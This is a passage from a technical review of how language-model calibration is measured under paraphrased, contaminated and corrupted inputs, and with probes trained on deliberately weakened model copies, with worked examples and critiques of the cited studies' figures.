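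*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) found that a model's estimated probabilities were mostly stable under ordinary paraphrases but less stable when the evidence in the prompt appeared in a different order.

### Do rewritten benchmarks resist contamination?

*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* tested 20 ways of rewriting contaminated benchmarks, using five benchmarks and ten models of 3 to 34 billion parameters. The researchers first used three detection methods to check that the models had not already been trained on the test items, then contaminated them deliberately. For mild contamination, they mixed the test items with 20,000 ordinary training examples and trained for one pass. For intensive contamination, they trained on the test items alone for three passes.

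They judged each rewriting method by comparing marks question by question. Let $R(M,D)$ be the list of right and wrong marks for a clean model M on the original benchmark D, let $D^S$ be the rewritten benchmark, and let $M^D$ be the contaminated model. With H as the share of questions on which two lists differ, the two measures are:

$$\text{Fidelity} = 1 - H\bigl(R(M,D),\,R(M,D^S)\bigr)$$

$$\text{Resistance} = 1 - H\bigl(R(M,D^S),\,R(M^D,D^S)\bigr)$$

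Fidelity is high if a clean model gets the same questions right before and after the rewriting. Resistance is high if contamination does not change a model's results on the rewritten questions. The table gives averages over the ten models on MMLU.

| Change to MMLU | Fidelity | Resistance, mild | Resistance, intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
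| Added wrong options | 0.918 | 0.876 | 0.854 |
| Reordered options | 0.814 | 0.891 | 0.868 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.855 |
| Six changes combined | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New recall questions based on the old ones | 0.655 | 0.971 | 0.965 |

Intensive contamination changed 14.8% of the marks on the original MMLU and 14.1% on the version with synonyms, so replacing words achieved almost nothing. Combining six changes reduced the figure to 11.1%, but it also changed the clean models' marks on nearly a third of the questions. No method that kept the meaning was significantly more resistant to contamination than the original on all five benchmarks. Writing new questions based on the old ones worked much better, though these questions no longer tested exactly the same thing.

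Heavy rewriting can also introduce errors. One combined method added a passage about the United States to the question "At what age can you vote?", which made the original answer wrong. A model that gave the right answer to the new question would be marked wrong and appear overconfident.

Low fidelity is less of a problem for calibration than for accuracy. Suppose a clean model knows the answers to half of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. If reordering the options makes it guess again, its answers switch between right and wrong on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of the guessed questions. Fidelity is then about 0.81, almost the same as in the table, although the model's knowledge has not changed. A well-calibrated model will give those guesses 25% confidence both times, so its calibration error will stay the same. The study did not record confidence, so this remains untested.

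### Confidence as a sign of contamination

Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024), in *PaCoST*, used rewording to look for contamination through confidence. A language model paraphrases each question, and the model under test answers both versions. The tester then asks it whether each answer is correct, and takes the probability of "Yes" as the confidence. With $d_i$ for the confidence on original question i minus the confidence on its paraphrase, the test statistic is

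$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the mean difference, $s_d$ its standard deviation and n the number of questions. If confidence is significantly higher on the originals (p below 0.05), the tester suspects contamination.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two small chat models on the answers to 1,000 questions from a test released after the models. Neither model's results were significant before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the p-value for Llama 2 was 0.00000006 on those questions and 0.92 on questions it had not seen. For Mistral, the values were 0.0002 and 0.75. They also checked ten public models on six benchmarks, and 24 of the 60 results were significant, compared with about three expected by chance.

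Those 60 tests had no clean model for comparison, so a paraphrase that made questions harder could have looked like contamination. A significant result may also reflect a very small difference. With 400 questions and a standard deviation of 0.2, a mean difference of 1.7 percentage points is significant but would hardly change an ECE.

A larger difference would mean that contamination can distort a calibration score even on reworded questions. Suppose a contaminated model has 97% confidence and 95% accuracy on the original questions. On paraphrases, its accuracy stays at 95% but its confidence falls to 88%, so it looks underconfident by 7 points instead of overconfident by 2. On new questions, it might have 85% confidence and 60% accuracy, which is an overconfidence of 25 points that neither score would reveal.

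Zhang and colleagues report one direct sign of such overconfidence. Their contaminated Llama model gave its chosen option a probability close to 1 whether or not the option was right. They mention this only to explain why another detection method failed, and they give no calibration figures.

### Rewording as a way to estimate confidence

A tester can also use paraphrases to calculate the confidence score itself. *SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with GPT-3. Asked whether Jay-Z will reach 60 before Kendrick Lamar, the model answered "No" with a probability of 92%, although Jay-Z is older. It answered "Yes" to two of four paraphrases and "No" to the other two. Since only half of these answers agree with the original answer, the method gives the original a confidence of 0.5.

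In general, if $y_0$ is the answer to the original question and $y_i$ the answer to paraphrase i, the confidence is a weighted average of their similarity s:

$$c = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,s(y_0,y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

The weight $w_i$ is larger for paraphrases that stay closer to the original question. Gao and colleagues tested five models on four question sets and reduced the ECE by an average of 50% compared with other methods. About five altered prompts gave most of the benefit. However, the team also varied the sampling randomness and chose the settings that gave the lowest ECE on 30 sample questions, so paraphrasing alone may not explain the whole improvement.

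Measuring confidence by agreement across paraphrases doesn't make a contaminated test reliable. If a model has memorised a fact and gives the same right answer to every paraphrase, its confidence is 1 and the question still looks easy. If it has memorised the answer only for the original wording, it may get the original right but give the same answer to only half the paraphrases. Its confidence of 0.5 fairly reflects how much its answer depends on the wording, but the calibration score counts it as underconfidence because it got the original right.

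Rewording can also make a confidence method less reliable if the tester adjusted it on the original questions. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) studies a method that returns a set of possible answers, designed to include the right one at a chosen rate. The usual guarantee of that rate applies if the questions used for adjustment and testing are either all original or all reworded. If only the test questions are reworded, the guarantee needs further conditions.

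### Facts that survive any wording

A more basic objection is that rewording a question doesn't remove what the model has learned from the web. A model that has read many times that Almaty was the capital of Kazakhstan in 1995 will give that answer however the tester words the question. Its high confidence is justified because it knows the fact, but the question doesn't test its calibration when it is uncertain, and rewording can't change that.

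A model can still give a memorised answer after the question is reworded, even if it learned that answer only from the test. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* included RepliQA, a set of questions about fictional people and places. Intensive contamination changed 40% of the marks on the original questions, 31% on versions with synonyms, and 4% on versions translated into Chinese. The last figure suggests that what the models had memorised in English helped them little in Chinese. On MMLU, however, translation made almost no difference to the effect of contamination.

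Developers can also train on paraphrases, deliberately or by accident. As described earlier, comparing original and reworded questions failed to detect models fine-tuned on a reworded copy of the test. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* detected them with newly generated questions of the same kind. Their accuracy was about 33 points lower on these questions than on the leaked paraphrases, after subtracting the clean model's gap.

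## What happens to calibration when the input is corrupted?

Unlike rewording, corruption damages the question, through typos, masked words, missing facts or noise in the data. If the damage hides something the answer depends on, the answer to a familiar question becomes uncertain, even for a model that knows the subject.

### The right confidence for a damaged question

The answer to "Which city was the capital of Kazakhstan in 1995?" is Almaty, but in 1997 the capital moved to the city now called Astana. A typo such as "Kazakhstn" leaves the question clear, so a model should stay as confident as before. If the tester blanks out the year, either city could be right, so the model should be less confident.

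Suppose a test has 100 such questions, half about years before the move and half about years after it, and the tester blanks out the year in 40 of them, 20 from each half. A model that knows the history can answer the 60 intact questions correctly but can only guess on the other 40. Its best possible accuracy is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. In general, if the damage hides the evidence in a share d of the questions and leaves k equally likely answers to each, the best possible accuracy is

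$$1 - d\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

A model that still gives every answer 95% confidence is overconfident by 0.15. The table compares this with two other ways of assigning confidence to the same answers.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on every question | 0.15 | 0.183 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 on every question | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| 1 on intact questions, 0.5 on blanked ones | 0 | 0.100 | 0.875 |

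The last two rows have the same ECE, but only in the last row does the confidence depend on the damage.

This uncertainty is induced, because the tester creates it on purpose. It is also aleatoric for the model, because knowing more about Kazakhstan would not recover the missing year.

### Damaged images

The method comes from image classification. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, took classifiers trained on two standard sets of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and tested them on images distorted in 16 ways, including blur, at five strengths each. Ideally, a classifier's confidence would fall as fast as its accuracy, and its calibration would stay the same.

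Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased, for every method of estimating uncertainty the researchers tested. Temperature scaling, which rescales a model's confidence by a constant chosen on clean data, gave a low ECE on clean images but a significantly higher one under heavy distortion. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked best, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

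The researchers found a similar problem when they replaced some values in ad-click data with random ones. Temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score on the corrupted data than leaving the probabilities unadjusted. Good calibration on clean inputs is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on corrupted ones.

Blur makes an object harder to see, but the original label still applies. In *Certainly Uncertain*, Chandu, Li and colleagues (2024) instead removed the object a question was about, to create images for models that answer visual questions. One program found and masked the object, and another filled the gap with plausible background. The question could no longer be answered from the picture, so the correct response became "I don't know". These images were one part of a larger set of answerable and unanswerable questions.

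Chandu and colleagues measured confidence by asking each model whether its own answer was correct and taking the probability of "yes". On the unanswerable questions, the open model Qwen-VL-Chat had an ECE of 0.79. Fine-tuning on the new data reduced this to 0.31, and accuracy on the whole test rose from 63.9% to 78.6%.

When evidence is missing from a question, a model that says "I don't know" with 95% confidence is right and nearly perfectly calibrated. The test therefore checks whether a model notices the missing evidence, but not whether it would give 50% confidence to an answer when the remaining evidence fits two answers equally well.

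### Typos in text

In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) measured how typos affect five decision models (the same kind of model as Jev) with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. A program swapped or replaced characters in 5%, 10% or 20% of the content words, but left words such as "not" and "never" unchanged to avoid reversing a sentence's meaning.

The test used 150 items from each of three sets. In e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In HANS, the model decides only whether one sentence follows from another, but in many pairs the second sentence doesn't follow from the first even though they share most of their words. The third set is invented emergency-room notes, which the model sorts by urgency. The table shows the results for the smallest model, Tev1-0.8B.

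| Question set | Words with typos | Change in accuracy | Change in ECE (95% interval) | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 5% | −0.020 | +0.001 (−0.03 to 0.04) | 2% |
| e-SNLI | 10% | −0.067 | +0.008 (−0.03 to 0.06) | 9% |
| e-SNLI | 20% | −0.100 | +0.030 (−0.02 to 0.09) | 17% |
| HANS | 10% | −0.027 | +0.060 (0.01 to 0.10) | 12% |
| HANS | 20% | −0.133 | +0.069 (−0.01 to 0.15) | 27% |
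| Emergency notes | 20% | −0.013 | −0.011 (−0.03 to 0.04) | 3% |

At 20% typos, accuracy on e-SNLI fell by 0.100, but the interval for the change in ECE includes zero and is too wide to show whether the model's confidence responded to the typos. On a larger clean sample of 300 items, the model averaged 84.8% confidence and 86.3% accuracy, with an ECE of 0.037. If its confidence had stayed the same while accuracy fell by 0.100, confidence would have exceeded accuracy by 0.085. ECE can't be smaller than this gap, so it would have risen by at least 0.048, and a rise of 0.048 is well inside the interval. Narrowing the margin of error to about 0.03 would take roughly 500 items.

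Larger models were less sensitive to typos. At a 20% typo rate on e-SNLI, 17% of the smallest model's answers changed, compared with 8.3% for each of two larger models and 5.0% for a third.

Changing the question set affected Tev1-0.8B's calibration more than adding typos did. On clean text, its ECE was 0.037 on e-SNLI and 0.213 on HANS, a difference about six times the estimated effect of the heaviest typos on e-SNLI. On HANS, it was right 66.3% of the time with 87.6% confidence, and its errors were concentrated on pairs where the shared words were misleading.

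The larger models' results on clean inputs don't clearly support Delaunay's conclusion that this pattern holds for models of every size. The 4-billion-parameter version of Tev1 had almost the same ECE on e-SNLI (0.029) and HANS (0.030), and the largest model, Clef-27B, had a lower ECE on HANS (0.032) than on e-SNLI (0.049).

### Synthetic and real typos

Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Unsure but Certain*, studied diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked answer and fill it in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They tested one of these models, LLaDA 8B, on 400 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, first clean and then with neighbouring characters swapped. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. In a further test, they replaced words with common misspellings from a Wikipedia list.

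| | Clean | Swapped characters | Real misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.560 | 0.373 | 0.765 |
| Mean confidence | 0.988 | 0.982 | not reported |
| ECE | 0.428 | 0.610 | not reported |
| AUROC | 0.666 | 0.575 | 0.633 |

The model was already badly overconfident on clean questions. Swapping characters lowered its accuracy by 0.187 but its confidence by only 0.006, so its overconfidence grew by almost as much as its accuracy fell.

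The result for real misspellings is harder to interpret, because accuracy was 20 points higher than on the clean questions. Misspellings are unlikely to make a model better at mathematics, so something else probably differed between the two runs. The accuracies are not comparable, and the smaller drop in AUROC is weak evidence that real misspellings do less harm than swapped characters. The 95% interval for the AUROC with swapped characters, 0.517 to 0.633, also just reaches the value for real misspellings.

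The real misspellings left every quantity unchanged because Wikipedia's list contains no numbers. The character swaps could affect digits, and they left all the numbers unchanged in only 46% of the problems. Swapping characters therefore introduced both harmless spelling errors and changes to the problem itself.

The calibration result also depended heavily on how the researchers measured confidence. When they sampled ten more answers to each swapped question and used the level of agreement as the confidence, the ECE fell from 0.610 to 0.117, and the AUROC was 0.842. The model and its original answers were the same in both cases.

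Ordinary left-to-right models were overconfident too. LLaMA 3 8B had 31.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.576 on the swapped questions, and its AUROC fell from 0.741 to 0.628. Qwen 2.5 7B's AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.624 to 0.612.

### Masked and deleted words

Typos usually leave a word recognisable, whereas masking or deletion removes it. Delaunay tested both on the smallest decision model, using 100 inputs from e-SNLI and the emergency notes. He first ranked the words in each input by their influence on the model's answer. He then removed between 1% and 50% of them, starting with the most influential, and measured how far the probability of the original answer fell. For comparison, he removed words in random order. These are the average falls on e-SNLI, using the ranking method with the largest effect:

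| Treatment of the words | Most influential words | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.664 | 0.195 |
| Replaced with a mask marker | 0.598 | 0.297 |

The probability fell much further when the model lost influential words than when it lost random ones. Masking random words had half as much effect as masking influential ones, and deleting random words had less than a third as much effect as deleting influential ones. Some of the fall after masking is therefore probably a reaction to the mask marker, which is rare in ordinary text.

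This does not yet test calibration. Delaunay chose the words by their effect on the model, so a larger fall was almost certain. He also did not record whether the original answer was still justified, and the model may have switched to a different answer with just as much confidence.

Yadav and colleagues also deleted words from GSM8K problems. LLaDA's AUROC was 0.589, slightly higher than with swapped characters. The deletions did not target necessary facts, so the results mix problems that can still be solved with problems that cannot. Deleting "blue" from "Anna buys 3 blue pens at $2 each" leaves the total at $6, but deleting the price makes the problem unanswerable.

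### Severity

If damage removes information that a model uses, more damage should lead to worse performance. Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, turned this into a test for model judges, which are language models that label or grade data in place of people. They gave GPT-5-mini 20 examples of each task, added increasing amounts of noise to the inputs, and ran every noise level five times. They then fitted a line to the results:

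$$P_{k,r} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 n_k + \varepsilon_{k,r}$$

Here $P_{k,r}$ is the performance in run r at noise level $n_k$, and $\varepsilon_{k,r}$ is random error. If the slope $\beta_1$ is significantly below zero, the task counts as sensitive to noise.

All four text tasks were sensitive to noise, which consisted of typos, dropped words and other lexical errors. In tables of data, where the researchers added random amounts to the numbers, only 49 of 138 classification tasks and 5 of 21 regression tasks were sensitive. At a 5% significance level, chance alone would produce up to about 7 positive results among the 138.

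Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest that the model may have memorised some of the insensitive datasets or relied on shortcuts. Memorisation is plausible because the tables come from a public repository that includes well-known datasets. But it should have raised the model's accuracy on clean data, which was generally lower on the insensitive tasks. A simpler explanation for many of these tasks is that the model was already doing little better than guessing, so noise couldn't make it much worse.

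Their test measures performance but not confidence. A tester could extend it by fitting the same line to confidence minus accuracy. The slope will be zero if confidence falls as fast as accuracy, and positive if the model grows more overconfident as the damage increases.

Discrimination may not change steadily with severity. When Yadav and colleagues varied the severity of the character swaps, LLaDA's accuracy fell steadily but its AUROC did not:

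| Severity | Clean | 5% | 10% | 15% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.666 | 0.627 | 0.614 | 0.575 | 0.671 |

At the highest severity, confidence ranked the answers as well as it did on clean questions. Heavy damage may make answers easier to rank by separating problems that are still readable from those that can't be recovered, but chance could also explain part of the rise. A tester who used only the 15% level would have seen the worst of the five results.

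At the 5% typo setting, none of Tev1-0.8B's answers to HANS changed. This is probably because the setting added no typos: HANS sentences are so short that 5% of their words rounds down to zero.

### Repair and recognition

A model may be able to reconstruct the damaged text from other clues. If it could restore half of the 40 missing years in the Kazakhstan example, its best possible accuracy would be 0.9 instead of 0.8, and 95% confidence would be too high by only 0.05. The tester should therefore compare confidence with the model's actual accuracy, not with an assumed limit.

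Yadav and colleagues tested whether LLaDA could repair damaged problems by asking it to rewrite each one it had got wrong and then solve the rewritten version. The rewrites recovered 74% of the original numbers on average, but the model reached the right answer only 23% of the time and repeated its earlier wrong answer 27% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model turns a damaged problem into a different but coherent one, and that its confidence reflects how well the solution fits that new problem.

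Memorisation causes a worse problem because a model may recognise a question from a fragment. If the question about 1995 was in its training data, it may answer "Almaty" even when the year is missing. That matches the answer key, so the model is marked correct on a question that nobody could answer from the text alone. The masked-question check for contamination described earlier relies on this ability to recognise fragments.

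One remedy is to pair each question with another that has a different answer but becomes the same text once corrupted. With the year blanked out, "Which city was the capital of Kazakhstan in 1995?" and the same question about 2005 are identical, but their answers are Almaty and Astana. A model that always gives the same answer to this text can be right on at most one of the two, whether or not it has memorised the original. Its accuracy on the pair is therefore at most 50%, and 95% confidence would be too high by at least 45 percentage points. Such pairs may be hard to write for questions that aren't multiple-choice or numerical.

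### Odd text and wrong answer keys

A model might also lower its confidence because the text looks strange, even if no information is missing. Yadav and colleagues trained a probe on LLaDA's internal activations to detect damaged questions, and it separated them from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.986. They then fitted the probe's output to predict which answers to the damaged questions were right. Its ECE was only 0.012, but its AUROC was 0.533, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. It behaved much like a constant confidence score, as would a model that lowered its confidence by the same amount on all damaged text.

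The best control is to damage a part of the input that the answer does not depend on. Chandu and colleagues removed random objects from images while keeping the question answerable. Performance did not change significantly, which suggests that the models were not simply reacting to traces of the editing. The researchers left these images out of the final dataset and gave no figures for the comparison.

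Corrupting the input can also make the answer key wrong. If swapping two digits changes "12 pens" to "21 pens", a model that correctly solves the new problem is marked wrong and looks overconfident. The faulty answer keys in Humanity's Last Exam have the same effect.

When software alters the inputs, it often fails to make the questions unanswerable. *Certainly Uncertain* reports that one author checked about 6,000 altered-image test items and discarded about 1,200. In some of these, the editing had failed to remove the object, or the question still had a reasonable answer.

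Yadav and colleagues tried two automatic checks on the swapped GSM8K problems. One accepted problems that still contained all the original numbers, which was 46% of them. The other used LLaMA 3 8B to judge whether the numbers and the question were unchanged, and accepted 28%. The two checks agreed only slightly more often than chance, so neither can replace human review. LLaDA's AUROC was still poor on the problems that each check accepted (0.550 and 0.542), so wrong answer keys are unlikely to explain its poor ranking.

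### A checking procedure

A tester can separate most of these effects by comparing several versions of the same question:

1. Keep a clean copy of each question. Make further copies with a necessary word damaged at three or more levels of severity, and control copies with the same amount of damage to unnecessary words.
2. Give the damaged copies to people who know the subject but haven't seen the originals. Ask them which answers still fit and how likely each one is. Correct the answer key or discard the question if the damage has changed its meaning.
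3. Give the model each copy in a separate conversation, and record its answer and confidence using the same method throughout.
4. Ask the model, again separately, to restore the damaged word. Report results for the questions it can restore apart from the rest.

For each level of damage, the change in overconfidence is the fall in accuracy minus the fall in confidence. In LLaDA's case this was 0.187 − 0.006 = 0.181. The control copies then help to explain the change:

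| Likely explanation | Necessary word damaged | Unnecessary words damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence follows the lost information | Accuracy and confidence fall equally | Neither changes |
| Confidence ignores the damage | Only accuracy falls | Neither changes |
| Confidence reacts to odd text | Both fall | Only confidence falls |
| The model repairs or recognises the question | Neither changes | Neither changes |

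Using the same questions in every version also reduces the effect of chance. In Delaunay's test with 20% typos on e-SNLI, 17% of the answers changed, so the standard error of the fall in accuracy was at most about 3.3 percentage points. With two separate samples of 150 questions, it would have been about 4.5 points.

The human ratings help show whether the model repaired the question or remembered it. If people can also work out the missing word, the model probably repaired the question from context. If they cannot, but the model still answers correctly far more often than the remaining options would allow, it has probably memorised the original, and the tester should leave that question out of the calibration score.

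## Can uncertainty be induced in the model instead of the question?

A researcher can create uncertainty by damaging the model instead of the easy questions. Hager and colleagues weakened copies of three language models until the copies made mistakes on easy questions, then used those mistakes to train probes for the original models. They call this artificial uncertainty. The method provides training data for a confidence estimator rather than a test set, and the researchers still needed hard questions to find out whether it worked.

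### What a probe learns from easy questions

The simplest kind of probe multiplies a vector of the model's internal activations, h, by a vector of weights, w, and converts the result into a probability:

$$c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training adjusts w and the constant b to reduce the average loss over a set of marked answers, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\ell = -\bigl[y\ln c + (1-y)\ln(1-c)\bigr]$$

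Suppose the model answers 970 of 1,000 training questions correctly. A probe that ignores the activations and always returns 0.97 has an average loss of 0.135, compared with 0.693 for one that always returns 0.5. A probe trained on these questions has only 30 wrong answers from which to learn how the activations differ when the model is about to make a mistake. If the model then gets 25% of a test right, a confidence of 0.97 is 72 percentage points too high.

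The result was very similar for Llama 3.1 8B. Hager and colleagues trained a probe on the model's answers to easy questions and tested it on GPQA, where the model was right 24.7% of the time. The probe had an ECE of 0.728 and a Brier score of 0.719. Assigning every answer a confidence of 0.975 would have given the same ECE and a Brier score of 0.716.

Probes can work on unfamiliar questions if their training set contains enough errors. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained linear probes on TriviaQA, using only the model's activations after it had read the question. The probes ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the comparison methods did on most other question sets, but not on GSM8K's mathematics problems.

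Long reasoning may make it harder for a probe to predict whether a model will succeed. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used probes to make this prediction before the model began its answer. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at its high reasoning setting, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 and a small neural network had one of 0.76. The models in Hager and colleagues' study wrote only brief reasoning, so the study's results may not carry over to models that reason at length.

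### Two ways to weaken a model

The first method is dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero. Developers often use it during training, to stop a network from relying too heavily on a few activations, and then turn it off. With a dropout rate r, each activation $h_j$ usually becomes

$$\tilde{h}_j = \frac{m_j h_j}{1-r}$$

where $m_j$ is 0 with probability r and 1 otherwise. Dividing by 1 − r keeps the average activation the same. Hager and colleagues applied dropout to the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. They used rates of 0.16 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.14 for Microsoft's Phi-4 and 0.10 for Google's Gemma 3 12B.

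The second method is unlearning, which trains a model to do worse on chosen examples. Ordinary training changes the parameters θ in the direction that reduces the loss on the right answer. Gradient ascent reverses the sign:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\nabla_{\theta}\,\ell(\theta_t;x,y)$$

Here x is the question, y the right answer and η the step size. Each small step makes the right answer less probable. Researchers usually apply unlearning to remove private or dangerous information, so they check that nobody can recover it. Hager and colleagues only needed the model to become less certain, and stopped after 1,000 steps for Llama and 600 for the other two models.

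The researchers chose gradient ascent after a trial on a smaller Llama model with 3 billion parameters. In that trial, gradient ascent reduced the probe's calibration error from 0.230 to 0.077. Negative preference optimisation, which penalises the model for giving the chosen answers more probability than a frozen copy does, increased the error to 0.266. Half of the 400 questions in the trial came from GPQA, so the choice of method depended on hard questions, although the researchers present their approach as needing none.

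With either method, the procedure is the same:

1. Weaken a copy of the model.
2. Give the copy easy questions and mark its answers.
3. Train a probe to predict those marks from the copy's activations.
4. Use the probe, unchanged, on the original model.

The last step works only if the copy's activations when it gets an easy question wrong resemble the original's when it gets a hard question wrong. Even if the copy makes more mistakes, its activations may not resemble the original's in this way.

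### How much to weaken the model

A weakened copy of the model still gets almost everything right if the damage is slight and almost everything wrong if it is severe, so researchers have to choose how much to damage it. A researcher with hard validation questions could try several settings and keep the one with the lowest Brier score. Without such questions, Hager and colleagues choose the setting whose probe gives the most varied predictions on 500 easy SciQ questions.

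The copy's accuracy limits how much a calibrated probe's predictions can vary. If the copy answers a share p of the questions correctly, its marks have a variance of p(1−p). The probe's predictions cannot vary more than the marks, so their standard deviation is at most $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This limit is 0.17 at 97% or 3% accuracy and 0.50 at 50%. A wide spread therefore suggests that the copy produced a useful mixture of right and wrong answers and that the probe learned to tell some of them apart.

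A badly calibrated probe can also give varied predictions, for example by reacting to random noise. Hager and colleagues show that settings with more varied predictions tended to have lower Brier scores for Llama on GPQA validation questions. A developer with no hard questions could not check whether this held for another model.

### Results on hard and easy questions

The easy training questions came from SciQ and CommonsenseQA, and each probe learned from 1,000 examples. The hard tests were GPQA and MMLU-Pro. Hager and colleagues tested three models on both, with one probe that read the activations before the answer and one that read them after, for a total of 12 settings. They also tested all the probes on ARC-Easy, which has simple school science questions on which the models scored 93 to 98%.

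These are the averages of the published scores, with equal weight for each setting:

| Probe trained on | Hard: Brier | Hard: ECE | Hard: AUROC | Easy: Brier | Easy: ECE | Easy: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| A copy with unlearning | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| A copy with dropout | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

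On the hard tests, dropout improved the Brier score in 11 of the 12 settings and unlearning improved it in 10. The improvements varied widely in size. With the probe applied to Llama after it answered MMLU-Pro questions, dropout reduced the score from 0.423 to 0.219. With the same kind of probe applied to Gemma on GPQA, dropout reduced it only from 0.598 to 0.531.

Almost all of the gain came from better calibration. With dropout, the AUROC fell in 6 of the 12 settings, including 5 of the 6 in which the probe read the activations after the answer. With unlearning, it fell in 8. Training on ambiguous questions instead of a weakened model improved the Brier score in only 8 settings.

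On easy questions, dropout made the Brier score worse in 5 of 6 settings, while unlearning made it worse in only one. Phi-4 answered 97.9% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly, but one of its dropout-trained probes had an ECE of 0.267. With accuracy that high, the probe must have been mostly underconfident. Hager and colleagues report that artificial uncertainty matched or beat the ordinary probe in every easy setting, but this is true only if one picks the better of the two methods for each setting after seeing the scores.

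The researchers also suggest that the method becomes more useful as models grow. To remove differences in accuracy, they compared the three models on 1,436 MMLU-Pro questions that all of them got right or all got wrong. The ordinary probes had higher Brier scores for larger models, while the other probes showed no clear trend. But the models have between 8 and 14 billion parameters and come from three developers, so something other than size could explain any difference.

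### Which layers receive the dropout

Adding dropout to the attention layers worked better than adding it to the MLP layers, the parts of the network that process each token separately. These are Llama's Brier scores:

| Test and probe position | No dropout | Attention layers | MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, before the answer | 0.719 | 0.267 | 0.550 |
| GPQA, after the answer | 0.494 | 0.227 | 0.242 |
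| MMLU-Pro, before the answer | 0.552 | 0.252 | 0.397 |
| MMLU-Pro, after the answer | 0.423 | 0.219 | 0.233 |

Hager and colleagues suggest that noise added earlier in the computation produces more realistic uncertainty, because the model then processes the noise normally. If the noise enters just before the probe reads the activations, the probe may learn to recognise the noise itself, much as Yadav and colleagues' probe learned to recognise damaged questions.

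The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Attention and MLP layers alternate throughout Llama, so noise in the attention layers does not always enter early in the network. The comparison also covers only one model.

### Comparison with a constant confidence

The table compares the best probe of each type with the constant-confidence benchmark, p(1−p). Choosing the best probes after the fact favours the probes.

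| Model and test | Accuracy | Best ordinary probe | Best probe with artificial uncertainty | Constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPQA | 0.247 | 0.494 | 0.227 | 0.186 |
| Phi-4, GPQA | 0.551 | 0.312 | 0.292 | 0.247 |
| Gemma 3 12B, GPQA | 0.323 | 0.598 | 0.330 | 0.219 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro | 0.366 | 0.423 | 0.219 | 0.232 |
| Phi-4, MMLU-Pro | 0.680 | 0.219 | 0.206 | 0.218 |
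| Gemma 3 12B, MMLU-Pro | 0.526 | 0.387 | 0.269 | 0.249 |

The best probe beats the constant in only two of the six cases, with skill scores of 0.056 and 0.053, just above the 0.05 minimum for a good forecast.

Comparing the probes with the constant in the table may be unfair to them, because that constant depends on the model's accuracy on new questions, which nobody knows in advance. But a constant of 0.5 doesn't require knowing the accuracy, and its Brier score is always 0.25. The best probes beat that score in three of the six cases.

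A mixture of easy and hard questions is a fairer test, because a single constant confidence cannot suit both. When half of Llama's questions come from ARC-Easy and half from GPQA, its accuracy is 0.588 and the best constant has a Brier score of 0.242. The dropout-trained probe that reads the activations after the answer beats this with 0.163, while the ordinary probe does worse, at 0.279. For Phi-4, the same kind of dropout-trained probe narrowly beats the constant, with a score of 0.173 against 0.180. For Gemma, only the probe trained with unlearning and read after the answer beats the constant, with 0.195 against 0.228.

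So the probes can help to distinguish easy sets from hard ones, even when they rank answers poorly within a hard set. But their confidence changes too little between sets, which is the hard-easy effect again. If the Llama probe's errors were mostly in one direction on each set, its mean confidence fell from about 0.73 on ARC-Easy to 0.43 on GPQA, while accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.25.

### Better calibration without better ranking

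Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, divide the expected Brier score into three parts that help to explain these results:

$$\text{Brier} = N + I + E\bigl[(P-q(P))^2\bigr]$$

N is the noise that would remain even with all the available information about an answer. I is the information lost when answers that are not equally likely to be right get the same confidence score. The last part is the mapping error, the squared gap between a confidence P and the accuracy q(P) of answers with that confidence.

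In their example, a model is right 80% of the time and always gives 90% confidence. Lowering the confidence to 80% removes the mapping error and reduces the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16. But if every wrong answer confuses minutes with hours, the errors are completely predictable, and the remaining 0.16 is all hidden information that no single confidence level for all answers can recover.

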